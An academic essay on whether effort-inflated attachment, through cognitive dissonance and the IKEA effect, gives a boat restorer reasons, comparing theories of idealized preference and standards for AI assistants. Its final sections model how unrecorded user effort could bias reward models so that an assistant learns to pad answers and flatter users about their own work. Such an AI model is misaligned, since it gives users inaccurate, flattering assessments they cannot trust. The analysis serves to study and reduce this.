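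These two ways of valuing have different consequences for a sale. If the boat matters as the particular thing it is, everyone has some reason not to break it up for parts, but it would still be the same boat with a new owner. Only its special relation to the restorer gives her a reason to keep it herself.

Consequentialists, who judge choices by how much good they produce, would object to preferring less value over more. But Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that they can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The restorer's old boat may then be worth more than its replacement, so she needs no bias to keep it, though a good enough replacement would still be worth more. People who share Cohen's intuition also disagree with each other. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*,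 distinguishes three ways to justify it and raises problems for two of them.

A skeptic could say that our preference for the people and things we already love is a bias, even if we are lucky to have it. Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler both resist this view of personal relationships. Kolodny argues that love is a response to a relationship as well as to a person. On this view, a mother has a reason to love her daughter that doesn't apply to the cleverer girl next door, and loving her daughter doesn't mean she is overrating her.

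*Does Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's Little Prince Commit the Sunk-Costs Fallacy?* (2014) applies a similar thought to the prince's rose. After looking after it, he finds a garden full of roses like it. He remains devoted to his own because he values his continuing relationship with it, which no other rose could give him. In *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs* (2013), Callahan reproduces an example from Elizabeth Anderson that is closer to the boatyard. A couple who have spent their lives building up a family restaurant refuse to sell it to a big chain because they don't want their life stories to be those of successful sellouts. Anderson says consequentialists would accuse them of irrationally counting sunk costs.

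But a long history with something is not enough to give someone a reason to keep it. The restorer may have gone to the same dentist for nine years without having any reason to turn down a better one. A boat also can't miss her or feel betrayed, so some of the best reasons for loyalty to people don't apply. She can say, though, that she gave this boat years of skilled attention, which shows in every joint, and that she put no such work into her dentist's practice. I find this a fairly persuasive reason to keep a boat, but not to make large sacrifices for one.

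Difficulty may be part of what makes such a history valuable. On Gwen Bradford's account (2015), Ellie's hard-won dinosaur skeleton is a greater achievement than Florence's lucky one, and the restorer's extra pride may be accurate for the same reason. But the value lies in restoring the boat, which she will have done whether she keeps it or sells it. Difficulty also can't make every aim worthwhile. Kauppinen, who largely agrees with Bradford about effort, gives the example of someone who copies out a celebrity gossip website by hand in case the internet connection fails. Similarly, a student who sits through electric shocks to join a dull discussion club hasn't achieved much.

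### Loyalty to an abusive group

A recruit whom fraternity members have beaten for ten weeks could use nearly all of these arguments. He could say that if he left, he would have suffered for nothing, that he shares a history only with this chapter, and that it was hard to get in. These arguments become stronger the more the members beat him. An account of reasons must be wrong somewhere if it lets people earn someone's loyalty by hurting him.

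Redemption can keep people in love affairs in the same way. The Prindle Institute applies Kelly's idea to Anna Karenina, who leaves her son and her place in society to be with Vronsky. The more she has given up for the relationship, the more she needs it to have been worth the sacrifice. Liu discusses Ian Dunkle's related worry that talk of redemption plays down people's hardships and can even excuse oppression. Liu replies that a redeemed event was just as bad when it happened and only counts for less in the person's life as a whole. This is a good answer about how to judge the past, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to stay.

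Defenders of history can give a better answer by requiring that the thing be worth caring about in the first place. Scheffler says that relationships create special responsibilities when people have reason to value them. The bias Cohen defends protects only what has value, and Kauppinen thinks a person who is sure a relationship will not improve should leave and forget what she has put into it. On these views, the beatings give the recruit no reason to stay in a group that isn't worth belonging to.

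I think this answer succeeds, but anyone who gives it concedes a good deal to the debunker. The recruit now has to judge whether the group is worthwhile, and that is the judgment dissonance is most likely to have inflated. He needs evidence that doesn't depend on his own enthusiasm, such as what former members say or whether he would want his younger brother to join. An adviser, human or machine, would need the same evidence before treating his loyalty as a reason. The boat passes this kind of test fairly easily. The surveyors call it ordinary, which is far from worthless, and it doesn't hurt anyone.

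### How far the argument reaches

The argument needs almost no change to work against merit beliefs. The restorer's opinion that her hull is among the best of its type is true or false whether or not Street is right about value, and dissonance is no guide to which. If the assistant is helping her set a price or decide whether the boat is fit to cross an ocean, it should discount her opinion, which here just means relying on the surveyors' evidence instead.

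Changes of taste are harder to judge. If the restorer has really come to enjoy heavy steering, her enjoyment is as real as anyone else's. Even a realist can accept that how good a boat is for her depends partly on how it feels to sail. But if she has only lowered her standards to suit the boat, there is no new enjoyment to respect.

The argument is weakest against her special attachment. She isn't claiming anything about the boat that a surveyor could refute, and the history she cares about really happened. That history could give her a reason to keep the boat even if she had never felt any discomfort about the nine years. Dissonance may still have made the attachment stronger than that reason supports, and we could fairly suspect this if she let her roof leak to pay for the mooring.

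The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third premise. Suppose some of her attachment gives her no reason to keep the boat. She would still grieve if she sold it, and Kauppinen points out that expecting to feel bad is an ordinary forward-looking reason, even when the feeling is irrational. An assistant that discounted the attachment completely would leave out this grief and recommend the wrong boat.

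A defender of full discounting could reply that grief fades, and that a good friend might accept a sad month for the sake of many better summers. A more serious reply is that the special attachment could be what her merit belief turned into once the surveyors had refuted it. At first she said that the boat was among the finest of its type. After the survey, she said that she had never cared about such things, and that the boat was hers. Dissonance theory predicts this change, because a person who can no longer reduce her discomfort in one way can try another. Her new claim is convenient because no evidence could count against it, and the hazed recruit ends up with the same kind of claim.

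This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to sort her attachment into parts, and it should make us less willing to take her latest explanation at face value. But it supports the first premise, that dissonance produced the attachment, rather than the third, that the attachment therefore gives her no reason. To support the third, the defender needs a principle that people's wants count only if they have a respectable cause. A mother's love for her child might then not count, since natural selection gave her the tendency and a year of lost sleep may have strengthened it. The defender could discount that love as well, which few people would accept, or could discount only those wants that a person would give up if she understood their cause. But that would no longer be full discounting, because some restorers would still want to work on their boats after learning about Festinger's theory of dissonance.

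## What theories of idealized preference would keep or remove

A rule that discounts only the wants a person would give up if she understood their cause already relies on idealized preferences. The idea of an idealized preference goes back at least to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874, and later writers have defined it in different ways.

To compare these theories, suppose the restorer wrongly believes her hull is among the best of its type. She also has a special attachment to the boat, and dissonance has strengthened both the belief and the attachment. She has just turned down the better boat in the listing.

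### Brandt: desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt proposed a partly psychological test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" and irrational if it would fade. The name is misleading, as Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, because Brandt borrowed only one part of what therapists do. In his version, the person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as she can and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence her with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation techniques.

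An assistant that followed these rules could not tell the restorer that a famous surveyor thinks little of her boat, or that her attachment is "just dissonance". It could show her moisture readings from the planks, the speeds of the two boats in the same wind, and the prices sister ships have sold for. It could also describe, in neutral terms, the research on effort and value.

Brandt applied the test to intrinsic desires, which are those a person would still have if she set aside a thing's likely consequences. If the restorer wants the boat partly because she expects it to hold its price, that desire isn't intrinsic, and a list of recent sales would probably end it. But her wish to keep the boat she restored is based mainly on the nine years she gave it. She already knows about those years, so the wish would probably survive the test, and Brandt would then call it rational whatever had produced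 it.

Brandt accepted that some desires would pass only because people had learned them too firmly in childhood for anything to dislodge them. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, since an alcoholic's desire to keep drinking after he has lost his family and his job would count as rational. Sennett suggests three categories instead: a desire would be irrational if the facts weakened it, rational if they created or strengthened it, and non-rational if they had no effect. The restorer's attachment would probably be non-rational, which seems a fairer description, because facts that don't change her attachment give her no reason to drop it but don't show that it is wise either.

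Both versions have trouble if considering the facts creates more dissonance. Eibach and Mock found that parents idealized parenthood more after considering only its costs. If the restorer spends an hour a day vividly picturing nine winters in a cold shed, she may feel she has more to justify and grow fonder of the boat. Brandt counts a desire as rational if his procedure would produce it, so the added attachment would pass his test. In Sennett's three categories, it would move from non-rational to rational. Brandt could reply that the effect would wear off with enough repetition, but this is a guess about psychology that needs evidence.

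### Whether telling people about the effect weakens it

No published experiment seems to have tested whether learning about the IKEA effect makes people value their own creations less, or whether learning about effort justification weakens it. *The IKEA Effect: Why We Overvalue Things We Build Ourselves*, a popular article, states that awareness "modestly reduces" the effect but cites no study.

In *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain*, participants created some shoes on a computer by clicking on panels that described the design, and watched other shoes being created. Their ratings later rose for the shoes they believed they had created, which were not the ones they had rated highly at the start. Correcting a false belief about who did the work might therefore lower how much a person values the result. A boat restorer who had forgotten that a yard laid her new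 deck might value the deck less once reminded, but the correction wouldn't affect how she values the rest of the boat, because she did that work herself.

Warnings about other biases have a mixed record. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) reports that people usually rated someone who made a decision in their favor as more moral, even if the decision was unjust. Self-interest affected participants' judgments less after the researchers taught them about this bias. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* predicts that abstract warnings won't reduce discriminatory behavior, but it describes one case in which a warning changed attitudes. After Jewish and Palestinian Israeli students read a short text about naïve realism, the tendency to assume that one sees a conflict as it really is, the right-wing students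 became more open to the other side's account.

If the restorer responds in the same way, a warning might change what she says about her boat but not whether she would sell it. But the comparison is loose, since most people would agree that self-interest shouldn't affect their judgment of a stranger's character, while the restorer may see nothing wrong with loving a boat because she worked on it.

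The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could have people assemble storage boxes, randomly assign them to read about the IKEA effect or about something else, and then ask them to bid on their boxes. They should also ask the builders what other people would bid, to see whether the warning affects only builders' beliefs about the boxes' merit. A lower bid on the first day might just mean that builders had guessed what the researchers wanted, so it would be worth having them return to bid again. Brandt's test also calls for repeated exposure to the information, which a single paragraph of warning would approximate poorly.

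### Harsanyi: preferences without errors

In 1982, the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's rational wants as the preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author quote this definition.

For the restorer, this means replacing her belief about the hull with what the surveys found, then correcting her reasoning. Perhaps she thinks selling would waste her nine years, even though the buyer would sail the boat every weekend. Once these errors are corrected, she can't keep the boat on the grounds that it is one of the best or that selling it would be a waste. She can still want to keep it because she restored it, since that desire doesn't depend on a mistake.

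The condition about her state of mind is harder to apply. Discomfort over the nine years is presumably not conducive to rational choice, so we should imagine her free of it. But if discomfort made her fonder of the boat five years ago, she may stay just as fond of it once she is calm.

We could instead imagine that she had always been calm and careful, so the dissonance artifact would never have formed. But that woman might never have bought a rotten hull. She would then have no nine years of restoration to care about, and we could learn little from her preferences about what the actual restorer should do.

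### Railton: what an informed adviser would want for her

A fully informed person may also have different needs from the person she is supposed to guide. In Crazy88's essay, someone who wants to see a movie should look up the session times, but a version of her who already knew them wouldn't want to. Likewise, the restorer may need to have her keel bolts inspected, although a version of her who knew their condition wouldn't bother.

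Peter Railton designed his theory to avoid this problem. In a 1986 passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, he imagines a person, A, becoming A+ by gaining unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about her psychology, history and circumstances. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position, not what A+ wants for herself.

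This procedure leaves the restorer unchanged. Her adviser knows exactly how much of her attachment to the boat came from dissonance, but uses that knowledge mainly to predict what would happen if she sold it. The adviser might foresee a month of grief followed by twenty better summers, and want her to sell. Perhaps she would also grow fond of the new boat, since people tend to like things more after choosing them. Or the adviser might foresee that she would see her old boat at its mooring every weekend and never stop regretting the sale.

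Railton's adviser could even want to preserve a dissonance artifact. If the restorer is happiest loving the boat somewhat more than its qualities or history justify, an adviser who cares about her happiness has no obvious reason to want her to love it less. Brandt's and Harsanyi's tests do not similarly allow an attachment to be kept because it is useful.

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) argues that Railton's account will have difficulty achieving all of his goals. He wants a person's good to depend on natural facts, independently of anyone's opinion, and also to have some normative force for her. The restorer could accept every prediction her adviser made and still ask why she should want what the adviser wants her to want.

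### Yudkowsky: more the people we wished we were

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a way to give a very powerful AI its goals. In his summary, which crazy88's essay quotes, it is what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". It relies on the wishes that would converge. The proposal is therefore about humanity, whose wishes would probably not converge on what to do with one boat. Crazy88's essay calls the version for a single individual Personal CEV.

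This theory gives weight to what the restorer wishes she were like. Suppose one restorer is ashamed of how badly she lets go of things, while another admires a grandmother who never gave up on anything. They are equally attached to the same kind of boat, and dissonance contributed equally to both attachments. If each became more like the person she wishes to be, the first would probably become less attached, but the second might become more attached. Dissonance could have affected these wishes too. Perhaps the second woman began to admire stubbornness in the sixth winter, when she needed a reason to go on.

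A comment on crazy88's essay suggests that an AI might begin by building a model that predicts a person's decisions. It would then separate her values from her beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. If someone reached for a glass of bleach that she thought was water, the corrected model would choose water. An AI could replace the restorer's belief about her hull in this way, but her special attachment contains no false belief to replace. The commenter concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* reports that Yudkowsky considered his proposal obsolete almost immediately and that no replacement has won wide acceptance.

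These theories mostly agree about the restorer's false belief and disagree about her attachment:

| Theory | What changes | Wanting the boat because it is one of the best | Wanting the boat because of the nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | She pictures the facts repeatedly and vividly | Probably goes | Stays unless the facts weaken it |
| Harsanyi | She has the facts, reasons carefully and is calm | Goes | Stays, unless we imagine her calm and careful in the past as well |
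| Railton | Nothing in her, but an informed version of her gives advice | Stays only if the adviser wants her to have it | Depends on how her life would go with each boat |
| Yudkowsky | She knows more and is more the person she wishes to be | Goes | Depends on how attached she wishes to be |

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* discusses this family of views and lists many ways to idealize a person, including removing her biases and removing attitudes she doesn't endorse. To remove her biases, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a bias. If effort justification counts, the restorer's own reflection won't affect whether her attachment is removed. If we remove only the attitudes she doesn't endorse, she decides what stays, though the disputed attachment may influence her decision.

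### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose the restorer rates the pleasure of sailing her own boat at 60 and of sailing the better boat at 80. Her attachment adds 30 to her own boat's rating. She can learn the facts and reflect on them before anyone alters her attachment, or an idealizing procedure can remove the attachment first.

If she learns the facts while she still loves the boat, she values keeping it at 90 and trading it at 80, so she keeps it. When she then considers whether to keep her attachment to the boat, she keeps that too, because without it she would trade and be 10 points worse off by her present values.

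If the procedure removes the attachment first, she compares 60 with 80 and trades. Then we tell her the same facts and ask whether she misses the attachment and would like it back. She declines, because the attachment would make her keep the old boat, which by her new values would leave her 20 points worse off.

She has made no factual or logical mistake in either order, and she approves of the result each time. If $m$ is the value of sailing her own boat, $a$ is the strength of her attachment and $b$ is the value of the better boat, the order matters when

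$$m < b < m+a$$

With the numbers above, that means any boat worth between 60 and 90 to her. In either order, she would accept a boat worth 95 and refuse one worth 55.

A procedure might remove only the part of her attachment that dissonance produced. If that part is 15 points, her rating of the boat falls to 75 and she trades, but if it is 5 points, her rating falls to 85 and she keeps the boat. Whether she trades then depends on a quantity that nobody knows how to measure in a single person.

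The advantage of letting her reflect as an owner is that the assistant serves a woman who actually has this attachment. In the other order, the procedure itself creates the indifference that leads her to sell. But when she reflects as an owner, her attachment influences her decision about whether to keep that attachment, and a hazed recruit who still loved his club would pass the same test just as easily. If both orders gave the same answer, we could be more confident in it.

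Theories of well-being face a related difficulty. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that such a theory threatens to become incoherent if a person's preferences determine what is better for her and her desires determine what is good for her. The boat example shows how changing preferences can cause trouble. If the restorer will prefer keeping the boat as long as she keeps it, and prefer having traded it once she has, she will later favor whichever choice she made.

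People who discuss AI raise the same worry about extrapolated volition. In the comments on Trott's *Alignment*, one critic cites the objection that a person's mood when she hears an argument could affect whether she comes to trust it, and that such small differences could grow. Another commenter accepts that human values depend on the path people take but thinks the result could still be very good, because there may be many futures people would love and an AI could pick any of them. A third suggests adding only a moderate amount of intelligence and reflection, since the process might give fairly consistent answers at first but never settle on one.

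These replies are reasonable if the aim is to avoid a terrible future. They help the restorer less, since she could be happy with either boat. Whoever chooses the order would in effect choose the boat for her, and she might reasonably object even if she would have been content afterward.

### Whether an ideal adviser would understand her

David Sobel objected to full-information theories in 1994, arguing in part that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Railton's adviser might therefore have to live with both boats. But if she started with the restorer's nine years, she would already love the old boat when she tried the better one.

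Sobel thought the best solution was for the adviser to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But the memories of many lives might change her outlook so much that she could no longer appreciate what the boat meant to a woman with only one life. Sobel also worried that the process could drive her mad, or that her actual self would seem so limited by comparison that she would think that self better off dead. Even before any of this, we would have to choose which adviser to consult, because one based on the restorer in her second year might say "sell", while one based on her in the ninth might say "keep".

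In an essay, Crazy88 responds with a parliamentary model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times and following different paths, then appoints some of them to a parliament where they vote and make trades. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and the vote combines their conflicting advice. Crazy88 admits that members might still look down on ordinary lives, and that random appointments could produce "a vote by the mad" if most possible lives would drive the person insane.

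For the restorer, the choice of members could largely decide the result. If most were versions of her who had restored this boat, they would probably vote to keep it, while versions who had bought another boat would see little reason to. Trading might help, since the owners could give way on matters they cared about less. But someone still has to decide how many of them to admit, which is much the same problem as choosing the order of steps.

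Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, rejects Sobel's demand for perfection. As Gwern reconstructs it, the argument assumes that an ideal judge must never err, and most of the difficulties disappear without that assumption. Crazy88 points out that a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, but an AI's method for estimating what that person values only has to be reasonably accurate. This is a good answer for a personal assistant. The restorer doesn't need to live every possible life to compare two boats, and could borrow the better one for a few weekends.

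In a 2006 dissertation described by Gwern, Anton Tupa goes further and argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. That is easy to believe about leaks and headroom, but less obvious about what nine years of work mean to the woman who did it, because a surveyor might know about that meaning without understanding it.

Connie Rosati developed a related objection in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A tactless man's ideal adviser would need empathy to understand how the man hurts his friends, but the man himself may lack that empathy. He may then be unmoved by what the adviser wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate lover would want her to. The restorer could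 say the same about an adviser who had learned to see boats as interchangeable.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness from the inside, the adviser would have to adapt to each so completely that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require all the information there is. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati further objects that full-information theories define a person by her current motives, when she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among the person's motives. The restorer's adviser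 would then have to consider her wish to be less stubborn.

David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks a person's desires determine her good should idealize those desires. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would always be right. Enoch's critics therefore need a reason to correct the restorer's desires that doesn't assume an independent fact about which boat is good for her.

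Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers this challenge despite his own objections to full-information theories. He argues that idealization should give a person a more accurate idea of what each option would be like for her. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might clean her palate between flavors, keep her equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case toothpaste has affected the first taste. These precautions make sense even if only her own liking determines which flavor is best for her.

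Sobel's reason for idealizing also helps us choose between the two orders for the restorer. Telling her about the survey gives her a more accurate idea of what it would be like to own each boat. But if she keeps her boat, she will own it as the woman who restored it, so removing her attachment before she compares them gives her a less accurate idea of that option. To judge the new boat as accurately, she would have to imagine how she would feel about it after several summers, when her grief might have faded. This favors informing her first and leaving the attachment in place, although it doesn't settle how to weigh her feelings now against her feelings later.

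### Standards for an assistant instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers should stop treating preferences, idealized or not, as the basic target. It argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, that preferences change over time and between contexts, and that some values may have no common scale. The last point applies to the worked case above, where adding 30 points of attachment to 60 points of sailing assumed that the restorer could express both in the same units. She may have no settled way to weigh one against the other until a listing forces her to invent one.

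Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. A system with a narrow task would follow standards specific to that task, while a general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant.

The same attachment could then count differently in different systems. A system that appraises boats for an insurer should ignore the restorer's feelings. One that sells boats for a broker should describe her boat honestly to buyers and accept that she may turn down a good offer. Her personal assistant should presumably tell her the truth about the survey if she asks, and it certainly shouldn't sell the boat without her permission. None of these systems would need to work out how much of her attachment came from dissonance.

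This is a large practical advantage, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem. People might agree that a good assistant serves its user's interests and still disagree about whether the restorer would be better off with the other boat. Some would expect an assistant to act like a tactful secretary and never mention the listing, while others would expect it to act like a frank friend and bring it up twice. To choose between them, the negotiators need some view of what is good for her, which the theories of idealized preference were meant to supply.

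Philosophers also continue to defend informed preference theories as accounts of welfare. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) concentrates on the welfare of individuals, because judging the welfare of whole societies raises further complications. This is compatible with much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. The restorer's informed preferences could be evidence of what is good for her, while the standards for her assistant would determine what it may do with that evidence. A good standard could forbid the assistant to arrange the exchange without telling her, even if it were fairly sure that she would be happier with the other boat.

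## How effort could enter a reward model

The restorer's assistant has general habits from its training on human judgments, whatever standards it follows. If effort inflated those judgments, the assistant could have picked up some of the inflation through the reward model before she mentioned her boat.

The usual way of collecting judgments gives effort little opportunity to do this, because the annotator wrote neither of the two answers she compares, and other people will use whatever the training produces. Suppose she values an answer at its quality, $q$, plus $b$ times the effort, $e$, that she has put into it. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, which is

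$$(q_A+b\,e_A)-(q_B+b\,e_B)=(q_A-q_B)+b\,(e_A-e_B)$$

If she put the same effort into both answers, or none into either, the last term is zero for any $b$. A tedious shift might make her think better of the job overall, but that wouldn't favor A over B. She is also working for strangers, and Zheng and Tang found that working hard for a stranger weakened people's response to a large reward.

One answer may take her more effort to read than the other. But her wages explain that effort, as the shipwright's do his, so dissonance theory gives little reason to expect her to overrate a dense answer. Pelled notes that people tend to prefer text that reads smoothly, which would favor the easier answer.

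Effort can still enter the reward model if a person has worked on only one of the things she compares, or if the answers differ in how they treat work she has already done. Both are more likely when users give the feedback than when paid annotators do.

### Drafts that users helped to write

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which she prefers. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that these choices help train later reward models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company has also trained a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

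When both answers are new, the user has put the same work into each. But suppose the restorer spends an evening with a chatbot on an article about her boat for a club magazine, rewriting her instructions and moving paragraphs around. The chatbot then offers a new version and asks which she prefers. She may choose the old one because it is better, or because she put an evening's work into it and is reluctant to give that up.

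It is unclear whether the IKEA effect extends to text. Pelled argues that it should, because assembling a text takes time and thought, as assembling a shelf does, and points to studies that found the effect for music playlists, presentations and software. But the weak result for uncustomized digital products in Pelled's own meta-analysis is a reason for doubt.

Research on writing with AI has mostly measured psychological ownership instead. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews studies in which people felt less ownership of a text the less of it they wrote. In one, whole-paragraph suggestions from an AI seemed to improve the writing but made it feel less like the writer's own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment with postcards in which people felt little ownership of a message written entirely by an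 AI, yet didn't name the AI as its author.

Users' sense of owning a generated text seems to depend more on what they do than on how well the text suits them. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but personalizing it was not enough by itself. The kind of text matters too. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a finding that people felt less ownership of AI-generated poems than of emails.

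Feeling that a draft is one's own differs from rating it highly. In *Owning what one did not make*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the feeling of ownership to controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it, and argue that selecting and editing can provide all three. They treat the IKEA effect separately.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who relied heavily on a language model found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without one. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays, and a thumbs-up button probably records something closer to satisfaction than to ownership. Both groups also reported struggling about equally with the writing, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one person has worked much harder than another.

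Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked people about effort and value together. Across three studies, 651 people each recalled a creative work they had made alone and another they had made with AI. In the second study, 250 British adults gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

| Rating | Made alone | Made with AI | Gap after adjusting for effort |
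|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 | |
| Contains the maker's love | 5.60 | 3.92 | Remains |
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 | Remains |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 | Disappears |
| Expensiveness | 3.19 | 2.83 | Reverses |

The result for quality is what we would expect if people judged their work partly by the effort it took, or if the extra effort had made the work better. Carson and colleagues conclude that effort justification can't explain their findings, because gaps remain after adjusting for effort. This is too strong, because they measured effort by asking people to remember it, and adjusting for a rough measure removes only part of effort's influence.

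The participants had also chosen when to use AI. Crafts and hobby projects were more than twice as common among the works they had made alone, and people may love a quilt more than a slide deck for reasons unrelated to effort. In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned people to think about either the passionate or the routine side of a work they had made alone. Which side they thought about didn't significantly change how much love they saw in the work.

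These studies make it plausible that users favor drafts they have worked on, but it is an inference that ownership or remembered effort biases their choice between two drafts. If the inference is right, the bias should be strongest among people who revise heavily, and it may shrink as AI does more of the writing.

### Edits and behavior logs

A developer could also treat an edit as a comparison in which the user's version beats the original. The version the user worked on would then win every pair. This would often be harmless, because someone who corrects a wrong date knew it was wrong before she did any work. Dissonance is more likely to affect which changes she keeps. After an hour of rearranging paragraphs, a user may not want to admit that the original order was better, and a log that stores only the final text would record the new order as an improvement. A developer could check by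 asking someone who had worked on neither version to compare them.

Personal agents can learn from what people do as well as from what they write. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written for them. Ownership accounted for 32% of the effect that a goal's authorship had on whether people later acted on it. That figure is a statistical estimate, because the experimenters could assign who wrote a goal but not how strongly people felt it was theirs. Still, an agent that judged goals by whether people followed through would tend to favor the style in which people write their own. It might then write goals for other users in that style, without the ownership that had helped people act on the originals.

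The restorer's agent could make a similar mistake about boats. It has logged that she often opens photographs of her own boat and dismisses listings for others. If her boat is heavy and slow with a long keel, the agent might conclude that she likes boats of that kind, when her attachment actually came from nine years of work on this one. When she asks it to charter a boat for a week in Greece, it would then find her another of the same kind, although she would have enjoyed a fast, light one.

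### Effort that shows in the text

An annotator may also give an answer credit for effort other than her own. This would be the effort heuristic, and it could favor answers that are long, display pages of reasoning, or take a long time to appear.

*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students about creative works by people and by AI. Videos of the process and records of the time spent had the most influence on how authentic and valuable the students considered a work, while visible imperfections had little. The students mostly preferred human work, and 72.9% were willing to pay more for it, but signs of effort also improved their opinion of AI-generated work. The survey was small and covered art rather than chatbot answers, but it suggests that people may reward apparent effort even when they know a machine did the work.

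A reward model that scores only text has no record of how long the annotator waited. But if slow answers tend to be long, and annotators rate them higher because of the wait, the model can learn to reward length. AI judges may add to the problem. *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, by Farzi, Dietz and Carton, cites an earlier finding that such judges rate longer answers higher regardless of quality.

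None of this requires dissonance, because the annotator didn't work on the answers and so has no effort of her own to justify. Her past could matter, though, if an answer praises struggle. Someone who has put a child through medical school might prefer an answer that says great sacrifices are always worth it in the end, because it makes her own sacrifice seem worthwhile. This is a conjecture, and it would take an experiment with matched answers to separate this effect from an ordinary liking for cheerful advice.

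### How unrecorded effort distorts a score

In all these cases, the reward model can give a visible feature credit that belongs to effort. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that users value a draft at

$$v=a\,x+b\,e$$

where $x$ is a feature that the reward model can detect, such as length, and $e$ is the effort that the user put in, which nobody recorded. A developer fits a straight line that predicts $v$ from $x$ alone. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of $x$ and $v$ divided by the variance of $x$. Substituting the formula for $v$ gives

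$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,a\,x+b\,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=a+b\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The last fraction is how much effort rises, on average, when $x$ rises by one unit. Let $a$ be 0.2, $b$ be 0.5 and the fraction be 0.6, since longer drafts usually take more work. The learned slope is then

$$0.2+0.5\times0.6=0.5$$

Length is worth 0.2 per unit to these users, but the model assigns it 0.5. The extra 0.3 is due to effort. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

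The error becomes harmful when the reward model scores answers that no user has worked on. Training will push the assistant to write longer answers, because each extra unit of length appears to add 0.5, though readers gain only 0.2. Even if readers slightly disliked length, so that $a$ was −0.1, the learned slope would be 0.2, and the assistant would learn to write longer answers that people enjoyed less. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong slope more precise.

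For a reward model that learns from comparisons, $x$ and $e$ are the differences between two drafts. The distortion disappears if effort never differs between the drafts, which is why the paid annotator's effort caused so little trouble. It also disappears if $e$ is unrelated to $x$.

The calculation is only approximate for the logistic formula that reward models use, because leaving a variable out of a logistic model also shrinks the remaining coefficients somewhat, even if the missing variable is unrelated to the other variables. If the effort that $x$ doesn't predict follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the learned coefficient in this example is about 0.48 instead of 0.5. A large reward model responds to thousands of features at once, and it may pick up effort through many of them. The inputs here are invented, so the example shows how the distortion arises but not how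 large it is in any real system.

Developers could reduce the distortion by recording a rough measure of effort, such as how many times a user revised a draft. They could then include it when they fit the reward model and set it to zero when they score new answers. This would not work perfectly, because revisions also improve drafts.

### Flattery of users' own work

The most likely practical result is an assistant that flatters people about what they have made. This can happen even when the user's effort is the same for both answers. The restorer might paste in her finished article and ask whether it is ready for the magazine. The assistant could call it wonderful in one answer and, in the other, point out that the opening is slow and that the claims about the hull contradict the survey. She did all the work before she saw either answer, but only the first answer implies that the work was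 worthwhile.

If $p$ is how much an answer praises her work, and praise is worth more to people who have worked harder, the gap between the two scores includes

$$b\,e\,(p_A-p_B)$$
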